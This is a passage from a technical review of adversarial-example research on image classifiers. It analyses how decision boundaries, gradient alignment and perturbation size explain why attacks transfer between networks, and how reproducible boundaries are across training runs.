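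These points were found with a line search in steps of 0.1 rather than a binary search, because the label can change several times along a line. On one image, ResNet-152's prediction became wrong after a short step along VGG-16's gradient, then switched between right and wrong before it stayed wrong.

Because a network's label can change back and forth, this measure also differs from the boundary distances in the 2017 study. Suppose the source network is wrong at distances between 1 and 2 and again beyond 6, and the target network is wrong from 4 onwards. The boundary distances are 1 and 4, but both networks are wrong only beyond 6. The overshoot argument therefore holds only if neither network returns to the correct label at a larger distance.

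### Shared errors with different labels

Two networks can have the same outline around the correct class but divide the space beyond it differently. When fast gradient steps computed on VGG-16 fooled two networks, they gave the same wrong label in 13% to 35% of cases. For the other two attacks, the highest rates of agreement were 40% and 43%. Agreement was highest between ResNets. In the map of the anemone fish, they also had the same first wrong label along the gradient, "orange".

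The networks usually made different mistakes, but they agreed far more often than by chance. Uniform random choice among the 999 wrong labels would produce a match 0.1% of the time. Chance agreement would be higher than this because the networks used some labels much more than others. VGG-16 labelled 15% of its perturbed images as jigsaw puzzles, and ResNet-50 labelled 12% that way. Even so, two networks drawing labels independently from such uneven distributions would agree only a few per cent of the time.

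An attacker who wants a particular wrong label has a much harder task. For each image, Liu and colleagues chose a label far in meaning from the true one and optimized a perturbation until one network gave that label. This worked every time on that network, at an RMSD of about 23. Other networks gave the chosen label in at most 4% of cases, and in at most 5% when the RMSD rose to about 31. A single gradient step failed even on the network used to compute it, probably because one line passes through the regions of so few labels.

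Other networks do have regions for the chosen label. Perturbations optimized on four networks together made the fifth predict that label in 11% to 46% of cases, at an RMSD of about 30. On a plane through one such perturbation, the four networks' regions for the chosen label aligned well, and the fifth network had a much smaller region with nearly the same centre.

Some researchers have used the difference between these success rates to argue against explaining transfer by similar boundaries, since networks with similar boundaries should assign the same labels. Katzir and Elovici reply that a perturbation transfers if the target network has any boundary between the original and the perturbed image. This is true by definition and answers the objection, but it only restates what transfer is and doesn't explain why the target network has a boundary there.

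### Gradients of newer networks

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison of gradients with ResNet-50 and three newer designs. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, while ViT and Swin divide an image into patches and weigh the patches against one another. They replaced each entry of a gradient with +1 or −1 according to its sign, or with 0 if it was tiny, and computed the cosine between different networks' simplified gradients on 100 images. The cosine was near zero between ordinary networks, as in 2016, but consistently positive between adversarially trained ones, even across designs.

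Their transfer results also resemble the earlier ones. A standard attack computed on ResNet-50 fooled the three other ordinary networks in 2.8% of cases when it could change each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255, and in 6.2% when the limit was 16. With the best of seven attacks, the rates were 14.3% and 71.9%. When the goal was to produce a chosen label, the standard attack never transferred, and the best one succeeded in 11.7% of cases at the larger limit.

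The standard attack's 6.2% is far below the rates Liu and colleagues found at an RMSD of 23. Its perturbations were probably much smaller. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reports that this kind of attack typically has an RMSD of only about 7 under a limit of 16, because it leaves many pixels almost unchanged. The newer networks may also be harder to fool, and the two studies cannot separate these explanations.

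The choice of source network made a large difference. Under the same limit of 16, the standard attack computed on an adversarially trained Swin fooled the four ordinary networks in 78.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues suspect that large perturbations often work by damaging the image's content, which would lower accuracy even if the networks shared no sensitivity, so they prefer the smaller limit. This distinction matters less for the question of where boundaries lie, because if a perturbation removes the features that every network relies on, all the networks have a boundary along that direction.

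The ripples may explain the role of adversarial training. If adversarial training smooths away the ripples specific to each network near an image, the remaining gradient should follow the broad decline that networks share. Wang and colleagues' maps are consistent with this, since the maps of adversarially trained networks concentrate on the objects in the image. But Wang and colleagues did not measure boundary distances, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

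Perturbations do not always transfer more often between networks with more similar input gradients. In *FlyHack*, individually scaled perturbations transferred less often between the fly networks than between convolutional ones, even though the fly networks' input gradients had an average cosine of 0.14, against −0.08 for convolutional networks of the same size. The convolutional figure comes from only three pairs of networks, so the comparison is weak.

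*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports a clearer result from an experiment that changed the gradients directly. Of 16 pairs of small digit networks, half were trained to have parallel gradients and half to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs. Either the gradients or something that changes with them therefore affects transfer, since training for perpendicular gradients may also move the outer boundaries apart. The ImageNet networks had nearly perpendicular gradients without any such training, yet large perturbations still transferred between them.

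### Perturbing inputs and perturbing representations

Two networks may agree on every input and still work differently inside. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use this to explain why some perturbations carry over and others do not. They consider a network that turns an input x into a list of H internal numbers, the representation φ(x), and computes its score as a weighted sum of them:

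f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks give every input the same score. Their decision boundaries are therefore identical, with an inter-boundary distance of zero in every direction, and any perturbation of the input has the same effect on both.

Suppose an attacker adds δ to the representation instead. The first network's score changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most damaging perturbation for the first network, the second network's score changes by cos θ times as much as the first's, where θ is the angle between w and Qw. This factor is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its average size is about √(2/(πH)). With H = 512 internal numbers, that is 0.035, so the perturbation has almost no effect on the second network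 even though the two boundaries coincide everywhere.

Trained networks do not compute identical functions, so Gupta and colleagues also tested the idea on ten ResNet18 networks with the same design and about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They optimized a single perturbation to make a network assign 20 images of one class to another chosen class. Perturbations of the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used in the optimization. Perturbations of internal layers worked on the networks used to optimize them but rarely on others, with occasional success at the first layer.

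The chosen label transferred here, unlike in the ImageNet experiments. There were only ten classes, the networks shared a design, and the perturbations were probably very large. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit allowed a change of a quarter of the brightness range. The contrast between pixels and layers is more informative than the success rates. Gupta and colleagues found that perturbations of representations could transfer between models that handle both images and text, but only when the representations had sufficiently similar geometry.

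Measuring how similar two networks' representations are is a poor substitute for comparing their boundaries. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared many convolutional networks using centered kernel alignment, a score based on whether the same pairs of inputs have similar representations in both networks. The scores lay between 0.32 and 0.57. A decision tree predicted the transfer rates of some attacks with over 90% accuracy, but the results varied between subsets of the data. Rotating a representation leaves the similarities between inputs unchanged, so the score cannot detect the kind of difference that stops a perturbation of representations from transferring in Gupta and colleagues' proof. The score also does not measure where either network's label changes.

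### Why some perturbations travel farther

The length of a perturbation accounts for much of the variation in how well different attacks transfer. Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on four ImageNet networks with seven optimization methods and tried them on nine others. Every method could change each pixel by at most 16, but the perturbations differed in RMSD, and those with larger RMSDs generally transferred better. When Chen and colleagues stopped every attack at an RMSD of 15, almost all the methods had similar transfer rates for each source network. In another test, they made the perturbations larger while keeping the source's loss at the same level, and transfer increased in every case.

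This supports the idea that distance matters, but only for methods that increase the same network's loss in slightly different ways. Wang and colleagues' attacks, which also change the objective or transform the inputs, ranged from 6.2% to 71.9% under the same per-pixel limit. Differences in RMSD could explain some of this range, but could hardly explain the effect of switching to an adversarially trained source.

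*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* adds the smoothness of the source network's loss as a factor. If the loss is very irregular, an attack can end at a peak that exists only in that network and disappears even when the same kind of network is trained on different data. A smoother loss has fewer such peaks, so the attack is more likely to fool other networks too. An attack could get stuck this way in a place like the hole in VGG-16's map.

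Similar boundaries between the classes may not even be necessary. Chen and Liu, in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, start from an earlier finding that perturbations can transfer from an inaccurate source model, whose boundaries presumably differ from the target's. They assume that natural images lie on a surface of low dimension, the data manifold, and that a two-class model's score is the product of two functions. One function says which class's examples x is closer to. The other depends on the distance d(x, G) from x to a set G, the model's approximation of the manifold:

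φ(x) = (r − d(x, G)) / (r + d(x, G))

At distances greater than r from G, this factor is negative and reverses the predicted class. Two models that disagree about the classes can therefore change their labels at similar distances from the data if they have learned similar shapes for the data. Chen and Liu prove that, in this setting, perturbations off the manifold can transfer from inaccurate source models.

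The theory would explain why the correct label fills a bounded area on all five ImageNet maps, but its simplest form predicts too many errors on noisy images. If G is a low-dimensional surface, almost any random direction leads directly away from it, so noise should change the label at about the same distance as an attack. However, the five networks still labelled 67% to 86% of the noisy images correctly at a size where most adversarial perturbations transferred. The distance from the data at which labels change must therefore depend strongly on direction, and the theory would need a more complicated G to reproduce this.

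## The same network trained several times on CIFAR-10

The five ImageNet networks had different designs and were compared on only one plane through one photograph. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of design from that of chance by training each network several times on CIFAR-10, from different random weights, and comparing the runs on hundreds of planes. Two runs of a ResNet-18 gave the same label at about 84% of the points. To judge whether that is high, we need to know where the points lie and how often unrelated networks would agree there.

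### Planes through three training images

Three images define a plane unless they lie on one line. Somepalli and colleagues draw training images x₁, x₂ and x₃ at random. One axis of the plane is x₂ − x₁, and the other is the part of x₃ − x₁ that is perpendicular to it. They then compare the two networks' labels at 2,500 points in a rectangle around the three images, which extends a tenth further on every side. The reproducibility score is the share of points where the labels agree, averaged over 500 planes:

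R = average over planes of (points with the same label / 2,500)

For each pair of architectures, they average this score over five training runs.

Most of the points are probably not very close to real images, although the planes are meant to stay close to them. A triangle fills at most half of the rectangle drawn around it, and at most 35% once the margin is added. If the points cover the rectangle evenly, at least 65% of them lie outside the triangle, where at least one of the three images has a negative weight in the mixture. Even inside the triangle, most points are blends of all three images.

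Somepalli and colleagues liken the score to "intersection over union", a common measure of overlap, but their formula gives the fraction of points that both networks label the same. For an agreement of 83.74%, the intersection over union would be 0.8374/(2 − 0.8374) = 72%.

Plain agreement would also be well above zero for two unrelated networks. Suppose that both use only the labels of the three corner images and assign each corner's label to a third of the plane. If the corners belong to three classes, the networks agree on a third of the points by chance. Exactly two corners share a class in 27% of draws, which raises chance agreement on those planes to five ninths, and all three share one in 1% of draws. Overall, the networks would agree on about 40% of the points. Real networks also use other labels, so chance agreement may be lower, but a score of 66% is still much closer to chance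 than it appears.

### Scores beside test accuracy

Somepalli and colleagues trained four of the networks with three optimizers, the procedures that adjust the weights. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) follows the gradient of the loss on small batches of images. Adam also adapts the step size for each weight. SAM (sharpness-aware minimization), which they combined with SGD, searches for weights where the loss is low and stays low nearby. MLP-Mixer, one of the networks, divides an image into patches as ViT does, but combines them with fully connected layers.

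| Network | Score with Adam | Score with SGD | Score with SGD and SAM | Test accuracy with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.81% | 83.74% | 87.22% | 95.30% |
| VGG | 81.19% | 80.92% | 84.21% | 93.13% |
| ViT | 69.55% | 75.13% | 75.19% | 75.49% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.80% | 66.51% | 68.06% | 82.04% |

The two more accurate networks reproduce their boundaries more consistently across training runs than the two less accurate ones. Differences in accuracy would likely produce this pattern even if design had no effect of its own, because networks that make more errors have more opportunities to differ. But accuracy doesn't explain everything, since ViT is 6.5 points less accurate than MLP-Mixer and its repeatability score is 8.6 points higher.

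SAM raised the score of ResNet-18 and VGG by more than three points, and their accuracy by less than one point. It had almost no effect on ViT. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that SGD gives more reproducible boundaries than Adam, but this holds for only two of the four networks.

Some of these differences may be sampling noise. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, computed the score for two ImageNet networks with ten different sets of planes. With 100 planes per set, the standard deviation was 1.54 percentage points. If it shrinks with the square root of the number of planes, it would be about 0.7 points with 500 planes. SAM's effect on ResNet-18 is far larger than that, but VGG's difference of 0.27 between Adam and SGD is smaller.

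### Agreement at the images and between them

The supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* shows how much the choice of points matters. It reports agreement between runs on the 10,000 test images and on 100,000 altered ones, which the experimenters had rotated, cropped, blurred, recoloured or otherwise distorted. Subtracting each figure from 100% gives the disagreement:

| Network | Test images | Altered test images | Planes |
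|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, the widest version | 3.8% | 15.2% | 13.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.0% | 16.0% | 16.3% |
| ViT | 13.1% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| MLP-Mixer | 17.5% | 30.1% | 33.5% |

Two ResNet-18s disagree four times as often on the planes as on test images, so near-identical predictions on test data are poor evidence that the networks' boundaries coincide between the images. The networks disagree about as often on the altered images, which depart from the test images in a more natural way, as on the planes. The higher disagreement is therefore not limited to blends of three pictures.

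The 86.9% agreement for ViT is odd given its test accuracy of 75.49%. Two networks with that accuracy can both be right on at most 75.49% of test images, so they would have to give the same wrong label on at least 11.4% of the images, which is almost half of each network's errors. The ViT in the supplement may have been more accurate.

### Architecture, width and distillation

The convolutional networks had similar boundaries, while those of ViT, MLP-Mixer and the fully connected network differed from these and from one another. On a plane through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, for example, every run of ViT and MLP-Mixer had a region labelled "automobile", which the convolutional networks lacked. The fully connected network had the most fragmented regions. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layers that follow, made little difference to the boundaries.

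Somepalli and colleagues report accuracies of 95.3% for ResNet-18 and 75.5% for ViT, so the two networks must disagree on at least 19.8% of test images. This contradicts their claim that the two, despite dramatically different boundaries, make similar predictions on test data. Some of the difference between architecture families is therefore a difference in accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show how much.

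Width has a clearer effect among the convolutional networks, and the widest WideResNet had the highest score, 86.61%. Distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher's outputs, also brought boundaries closer together. Nearly every student agreed with its teacher more than did an ordinarily trained network with the same design and starting weights as the student. The teacher's outputs therefore carry information about its regions on the planes as well as its answers on the training images.

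### Regions that do not repeat

Widening a network does not always lower its test error. Somepalli and colleagues varied the width (number of filters) of ResNet-18, whose standard width is 64. They trained each version for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data), once with correct labels and once with 20% of the training labels changed to random wrong ones. With the noisy labels, test error fell until width 4, rose to a peak at width 10 and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the width at which a network is just large enough to fit its training data.

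At width 4, the network fitted only one of three correctly labelled images on an example plane. At width 10 it fitted all three, but the plane was split into many small regions. By width 20 most of this fragmentation was gone. To check the pattern more broadly, Somepalli and colleagues counted the connected regions on each of 1,000 planes. The average count peaked sharply near width 10 with noisy labels and had a smaller peak near width 7 with clean labels.

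The fragments did not repeat when the network started from different weights. The reproducibility score dropped at the threshold and was high on both sides of it. Changing the random sampling of the training data instead of the starting weights produced a similar curve. Very narrow networks scored high despite fitting the data badly, because simple boundaries are easy to repeat even when they are wrong. A high score alone therefore does not show that the boundaries are accurate.

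Networks wider than 10 fit more of the mislabelled images with fewer regions, so the wrong labels alone don't explain the fragments, even though a network that fits a mislabelled image must surround it with a region of the wrong class. Somepalli and colleagues also measured distances from images to the edge of their region by bisection in ten random directions. Beyond width 10 these distances grew, even for mislabelled images, while test error fell. They infer that most of the fragments are unnecessary oscillations. Bisection can miss a nearby fragment, so it probably overstated the distances most at width 10. Correcting for this would make the growth larger and strengthen their case.

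### Far from real images

The boundaries look very different on planes through meaningless images. When Somepalli and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the three corner images, the planes showed mostly large, smooth regions. On planes through uniform noise, where every pixel value is random, DenseNet (another convolutional network) labelled everything "bird", and ViT used only the labels "frog" and "automobile".

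Their Lemma 2.1 offers a general reason. Let f be one of a network's outputs, between 0 and 1, for images with n pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose that f is smooth in the sense that, for any two images,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n) · ‖x − y‖

The longest possible move in this space is √n, so L limits how much f can change from one corner to the opposite one. If f̄ is the median of f, a uniformly random image satisfies |f(x) − f̄| ≤ t with probability at least

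1 − L · exp(−πnt²/L²) / (πt√n)

The published statement has 2π in the exponent, but the proof supports only π.

The proof starts with the half of the space where f is at or below its median, f̄. In many dimensions, almost every point lies a short distance from any set that fills half the space. Almost every noise image is therefore close to an image where f is at most f̄, and because f is smooth, its value at the noise image can't be far above f̄. The same argument with the other half shows that f is rarely far below f̄.

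For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072. With L = 1 and t = 0.1, the probability of a deviation larger than 0.1 is below 10⁻⁴⁰. But with L = 1, a score can change from 0 to 1 only across the full diagonal of the space. The digit network of 2017 was much less smooth. Its boundary in the adversarial direction was on average 1.64 from the image. If its score for the correct class started near 1, it fell by at least half over that distance, so L was at least 0.5 × 28/1.64 = 8.5. The lemma then guarantees only a 31% probability that the deviation is at most 0.1, and a larger L would weaken the guarantee further. Even nearly constant scores produce a constant label only if one class has a clear lead. The plots are better evidence than the lemma that real networks behave this way.

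If each network gives almost all noise a single label, agreement on noise depends on whether the two networks happen to share that label. DenseNet and ViT disagree on all the noise planes, although DenseNet has no boundary in them. Two networks with the same default label would agree perfectly on noise, but this would not show how closely their boundaries match around real images.

Default labels give another reason to doubt the 2017 measurement along random directions, which ended at noise and may mostly have tested the boundary with one class. If the source and target have different default labels, the two distances may be to boundaries between different pairs of classes. If the target's default label is the original image's class, the target may have no crossing. Results from such directions should therefore include the class on the far side of each crossing.

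### Disagreement and test error

In *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, Lei, He and colleagues (2022) define "algorithm decision boundary variability" (AV) as the probability that two training runs give different labels to an input drawn from the data distribution. To have enough inputs, they generated 100,000 artificial images for CIFAR-10 and another 100,000 for CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. They trained each combination of network and training method ten times.

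AV followed test error closely. Both fell during training and as the training set grew from 2,000 to 50,000 images. With 20% wrong labels, both went through a double descent during training. Among 50 convolutional networks of different widths and depths, the rank correlation between AV and test accuracy had an absolute value above 0.9. Lei and colleagues call this correlation positive in one place, probably by mistake, since the rest of their results show that accuracy falls as AV rises.

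They also prove that the average test error is at least

1 − √(1 − AV)

To see why, suppose that a random training run gives some image the label i with probability pᵢ. Two runs agree on it with probability Σpᵢ². The probability that one run is correct is at most the largest pᵢ, which is at most the square root of that sum. Averaging over images gives the bound, because the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average.

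When two networks disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error is at least half their disagreement. The bound adds little to this. For the ResNet-18s of Somepalli and colleagues, half of 4.04% is 2.02%, and the theorem raises this minimum to 2.04%. The networks' actual error was 4.70%. Low variability does not guarantee low error, because a network that always answers "frog" would have an AV of zero and an error of 90% on CIFAR-10. But experiments have found that the two go together in ordinary training.

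Despite its name, AV measures label changes rather than how far a boundary moves. A tiny shift changes many labels if many images lie next to the boundary, while a large shift through a region with no images changes none.

Runs that give the same labels can also differ in how close they come to changing them. In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023), Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues trained sets of 100 small convolutional networks on two CIFAR-10 classes. They found networks that had similar accuracy and disagreed with the average of the others by similar amounts, but one of these networks had a small lead for the predicted class on more images. They suggest that this network could be easier to attack. A small lead suggests a nearby boundary, but the distance also depends on how fast the lead falls as the image changes, which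 they did not measure.

### Similarity by attack transferability

To compare two networks, Hwang and colleagues take images that both label correctly, alter them to fool one network and count how many the other mislabels, then repeat this with the networks swapped. The attack takes 50 steps and can change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. Their score, similarity by attack transferability (SAT), is the natural logarithm of the average success rate over the two directions, in per cent, so its maximum is ln 100 ≈ 4.6.

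They applied it to 69 ImageNet architectures with accuracies between 79% and 83%, which largely removes the confusion between design and accuracy. They also trained 21 ResNet-50s and 16 ViT-S networks from different starting weights. The percentages here undo the logarithm of the published averages:

| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
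| Learning rate and similar settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method, such as augmentation or type of supervision | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

Across the 69 architectures, the average was 2.73, or 15%. Hwang and colleagues thus agree with Somepalli and colleagues that changing the architecture matters much more than changing the starting weights. Both groups also found that an architecture's broad design matters more than details such as the exact type of convolution.

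The two studies disagree on which architectures give the most similar networks when retrained. On the planes, two ResNet-18s agreed much more than two ViTs, but a pair of ResNet-50s has almost the same SAT as a pair of ViT-S networks. The most likely reason is that ViT was 20 percentage points less accurate than ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, though the datasets, training and measures also differ. The studies also disagree on how similar MLP-Mixer is to ViT. The two differed clearly on the planes, but Hwang and colleagues found two MLP-Mixer-type networks in the same cluster as ViT-S. In their clustering, ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, was grouped with the transformer Swin, which has a similar first layer.

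Hwang and colleagues argue for SAT because, they say, it predicts how much two networks gain from being combined. Among eight architectures, pairs with a lower SAT improved more when combined, while neither the reproducibility score nor the 2017 distance measure showed the expected relation. The comparison also tested the 2017 measure on newer networks, but it did not fully repeat the 2017 work. They report that the measure often failed to converge and showed very small differences, and they give no boundary distances.

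SAT has a different weakness as a measure of where boundaries lie. Its attack does not stop at the source network's boundary, so a success may come from going far past it, and a failure may come from a poorly chosen direction. SAT is also itself a transfer rate, so testing whether nearby boundaries cause transfer requires a separate measurement of the boundaries.

### Do adversarially trained networks resemble one another more?

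Separately trained networks often have similar internal representations. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022) reports that networks of different architectures become more similar as they become more robust to adversarial perturbations. The method alters an image of another class until one network represents it almost like a target image, then gives the altered image to a second network. If the second network relies on the same features, it should also represent the image like the target. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) similarly found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 led different architectures to ignore much the same changes to an image.

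Networks with similar representations can still assign different labels. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) compared networks adversarially trained at the same strength. As robustness rose, the networks' predictions agreed less on ordinary images and more on the specially altered ones. Their representations of ordinary images became more alike on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 only one of four similarity measures showed a significant trend.

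Lei and colleagues' results agree with this, since adversarial training raised AV and lowered accuracy. Hwang and colleagues found an average SAT of only 3.15 among five ResNet-18s trained with different adversarial methods. This figure is harder to interpret, because robust networks resist small perturbations whether they were crafted against that network or another one.

Lower accuracy probably accounts for some of the disagreement, but not all of it. Klabunde and colleagues took the most robust ImageNet networks and replaced each one's final layer, which turns representations into class scores, with a new layer trained on that network's existing representations. The new versions were less accurate than the originals but agreed with one another more than either the originals or ordinary networks did. Much of the disagreement must therefore have come from the original final layers.

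This may explain why adversarially trained networks disagree more even though the newer ImageNet comparison found that their gradients are better aligned. Two flat boundaries can be parallel and still lie at different distances from an image. If robust networks learn similar features but their final layers place the boundaries at different points along those features, their gradients will point in similar directions, but the networks will label images between the boundaries differently. Klabunde and colleagues did not measure boundary distances, so this explanation remains untested.

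## How many directions lead to a nearby boundary

Most of the measurements so far follow one line or one plane from each image, so they reveal little about how many directions reach the boundary early. Tramèr and colleagues tried to count these directions in 2017, because they expected two networks to share more of them if each network had many. They counted only directions at right angles to one another, because almost any small change to a direction that reaches the boundary early gives another that does too, and the count would otherwise have no limit.

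### Directions tilted around the gradient

Suppose that a step of length ε must raise the loss by γ to cause an error. If the loss is roughly linear near the image, a step at an angle to the gradient raises it by ε‖∇J‖ times the cosine of that angle. The cosine must therefore be at least

a = γ / (ε‖∇J‖)

Lemma 1 in the 2017 preprint gives the largest number of mutually orthogonal directions that can meet this condition in a space of n dimensions:

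k = min(⌊1/a²⌋, n)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The limit follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The squared cosines between the gradient and any set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so k directions with cosines of at least a must satisfy ka² ≤ 1. Tilting the k directions evenly around the gradient reaches the limit, because each then has a cosine of 1/√k with it. For 44 directions, the cosine is 0.15 and the angle is 81°, which is close to a right angle, but a random direction in 784 dimensions typically has a cosine of only 0.036.

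The preprint inverts a, printing it as ε‖∇J‖/γ instead of γ/(ε‖∇J‖). Its verbal summary is also reversed, since the number of directions should fall as γ grows and rise as ε grows. The error probably did no harm, because Tramèr and colleagues tried several values of γ when they didn't know the right one and kept the one that gave the most successful perturbations.

The method was applied to two pairs of digit networks, with steps of length 5. In the fully connected pair, the source was a shallower version of the target.

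| Pair of networks | Orthogonal directions that fool the source | Of these, directions that also fool the target | Random points in the spanned space that fool the source | Random points that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The counts are averages over images, and the most vulnerable images had over 200 directions on the fully connected source.

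The success rates for random points depend on how the experimenters mixed the directions, which the preprint does not specify, so they may not show that the whole space between the directions is adversarial. If all the weights in a mixture are positive, its cosine with the gradient is typically around 0.8, so most of the random points are close to an ordinary gradient step. If weights can also be negative, half of the mixtures lower the loss of a linear model, and a success rate of 99% would mean that the boundary is also near on the opposite side of the image. Positive weights would fit the convolutional result well, since only 15% of the separate directions transferred but 63% of the random points fooled the target, close to the 68% for plain gradient steps. The counts of separate directions are therefore better evidence of how much two networks share than the success rates for random points.

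Those counts may overstate how different the perturbations are. Tramèr and colleagues clip the perturbed images to the valid pixel range, which changes the perturbations' directions, and the clipped perturbations may all have a component in common. When Paiton and colleagues checked the method on 100 digit images, they found no exactly orthogonal pair of clipped perturbations, and they conclude that the subspaces are ill-defined. This goes a little too far, since vectors can span 44 dimensions without being orthogonal, as long as none of them is a combination of the others.

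The malware experiment avoids this problem. Tramèr and colleagues divided the most influential features into separate groups of at most ten and flipped one group at a time. The perturbations shared no features, so they were exactly orthogonal. On average, 42 of them made the source network misclassify the app, and 22 of these also made the target network misclassify it. The share that transferred, 52%, is close to the 56% for the fully connected digit networks. Flipping ten random features caused no more errors than leaving the app unchanged.

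### Why more directions make an overlap likelier

The more dimensions the first network's subspace has, the closer the second network's boundary lies within it. By the √(n/k) rule of Fawzi and colleagues, the nearest point of an unrelated flat boundary is about 20 margins away in a plane, 7 in a subspace of 15 dimensions and 4 in one of 44. The two networks need not share a direction for this to happen, since two unrelated 44-dimensional subspaces of a 784-dimensional space usually meet only at the image itself.

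Chance alone still does not explain the transfer between the digit networks. If the target's margin is 1.64, the mean distance in the adversarial direction in the other 2017 experiment, the nearest point of an unrelated boundary within the 44-dimensional subspace would be 6.9 away, too far for a step of 5 to reach. A single random direction would usually have to go much farther to reach the boundary than the best direction in the subspace. Even with a margin of only 0.75, fewer than one in 10,000 random directions would cross a flat boundary within a distance of 5. On average, more than half of the source's directions did, so the two boundaries are related, unless clipping gave all the perturbations a component that would confuse any network.

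The √(n/k) rule also holds for curved boundaries if they are not too curved. To define this, Fawzi and colleagues take each point of the boundary between two classes and fit the largest possible ball that touches it there without crossing the boundary, on whichever side has less room. If R is the radius of the smallest such ball along the whole boundary, and m is the margin, the condition is roughly

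R ≥ 5(n/k)m

With high probability, the distance to the boundary within a random k-dimensional subspace is then between about 0.9 and 1.5 times √(n/k) margins, apart from corrections that shrink to zero as k grows. If the subspace has a hundredth of the input's dimensions, R must be at least 500 margins.

Fawzi and colleagues could not measure R directly in so many dimensions, so they drew slices through images, each spanned by the shortest perturbation and a random direction. In these slices, the boundaries curved very little except where those of different classes met. The distances they measured also fit the rule. For a small CIFAR-10 network, distances in random subspaces of about 31 dimensions averaged 1.10 times the prediction.

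The boundary could still curve strongly in a few directions, which random slices would mostly miss. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that, near natural images, the boundary is flat in most directions and significantly curved in very few.

### A search for the fifty nearest crossings

Paiton and colleagues begin by looking for the shortest perturbation of an image that changes its label. They then look for the shortest one at right angles to the first, then for the shortest at right angles to both, and so on. At each step, an optimizer minimizes

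1/J(x + δ) + c‖δ‖

where δ is the perturbation, J is the loss and c is a weight that a binary search adjusts. The optimizer accepts only perturbations that cause an error, keep all pixels within the valid range and are orthogonal to the earlier ones, so no clipping is necessary. The distances it finds are upper limits, because it can miss a shorter perturbation. Taking the best direction at each step also does not guarantee the best set of fifty.

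This is a stricter test than the 2017 count. On a flat boundary, 44 directions tilted around the gradient can all reach the boundary. The new search takes the perpendicular direction in its first step, which leaves only directions parallel to that boundary, and these never reach it. On CIFAR-10, an image's class has boundaries with nine other classes. If all nine were flat, a perfect search would end after at most nine directions. Paiton and colleagues found fifty for every one of their 100 test images, so six or more of each image's directions must reach the same boundary. Either that boundary bends around the image, or the search was imprecise and left part of the perpendicular direction available to later steps.

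Tramèr and colleagues had tried something similar with a second-order approximation of the loss at the image, but found only one direction, because the best perturbation at right angles to it did not fool the network. Their approximation holds only close to the image, whereas the newer search uses the network itself until it reaches the boundary.

The appendix gives the accuracy that remains after perturbations of various lengths along the first ten directions. Dividing this by the original accuracy gives the share of images whose boundary lies farther away than that length. The table shows the remaining share, whose boundary lies within that length. Both networks are ResNet-50s, one trained ordinarily and the other adversarially.

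| Direction | Ordinary: boundary within 0.1 | Ordinary: within 0.25 | Adversarially trained: within 0.5 | Adversarially trained: within 1 | Adversarially trained: within 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 46% | 98% | 28% | 60% | 97% |
| 2nd | 34% | 95% | 7% | 40% | 94% |
| 5th | 17% | 92% | 4% | 28% | 85% |
| 10th | 12% | 89% | 4% | 19% | 81% |

A distance of 0.25 corresponds to an RMSD of 1.2 brightness levels out of 255. For 89% of the images, the ordinary network's boundary is within this distance even in the tenth direction. In a random ten-dimensional subspace, a flat boundary would typically be 17 or 18 margins away. Adversarial training moves the boundary several times farther out, but the distances still grow slowly from one direction to the next. They rise smoothly up to the fiftieth direction, fastest over the first few. The perturbations become noticeable at about the twentieth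 direction for the adversarially trained network and only after the fiftieth for the ordinary one.

The results for digits are weaker, although Paiton and colleagues describe them as largely consistent. On the ordinary MNIST network, a distance of 2 reaches the boundary in the first direction for 98% of images, the same share that a distance of 0.25 reaches on CIFAR-10. In the tenth direction, a distance of 2 reaches the boundary for only about 5% of MNIST images. The search also found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digit images. Paiton and colleagues suggest that this is because most digit pixels are already at or near the limits of the valid range.

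Paiton and colleagues sampled 100 random mixtures of the fifty directions per subspace to test whether the boundary is also near between those directions. Among the mixtures that met a boundary, the distance to it rose smoothly as the researchers added directions. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along either of them, though this difference was less pronounced after adversarial training. They conclude that the boundary is close to images throughout large, continuous subspaces, and that adversarial examples are neither isolated points nor the result of sharp protrusions.

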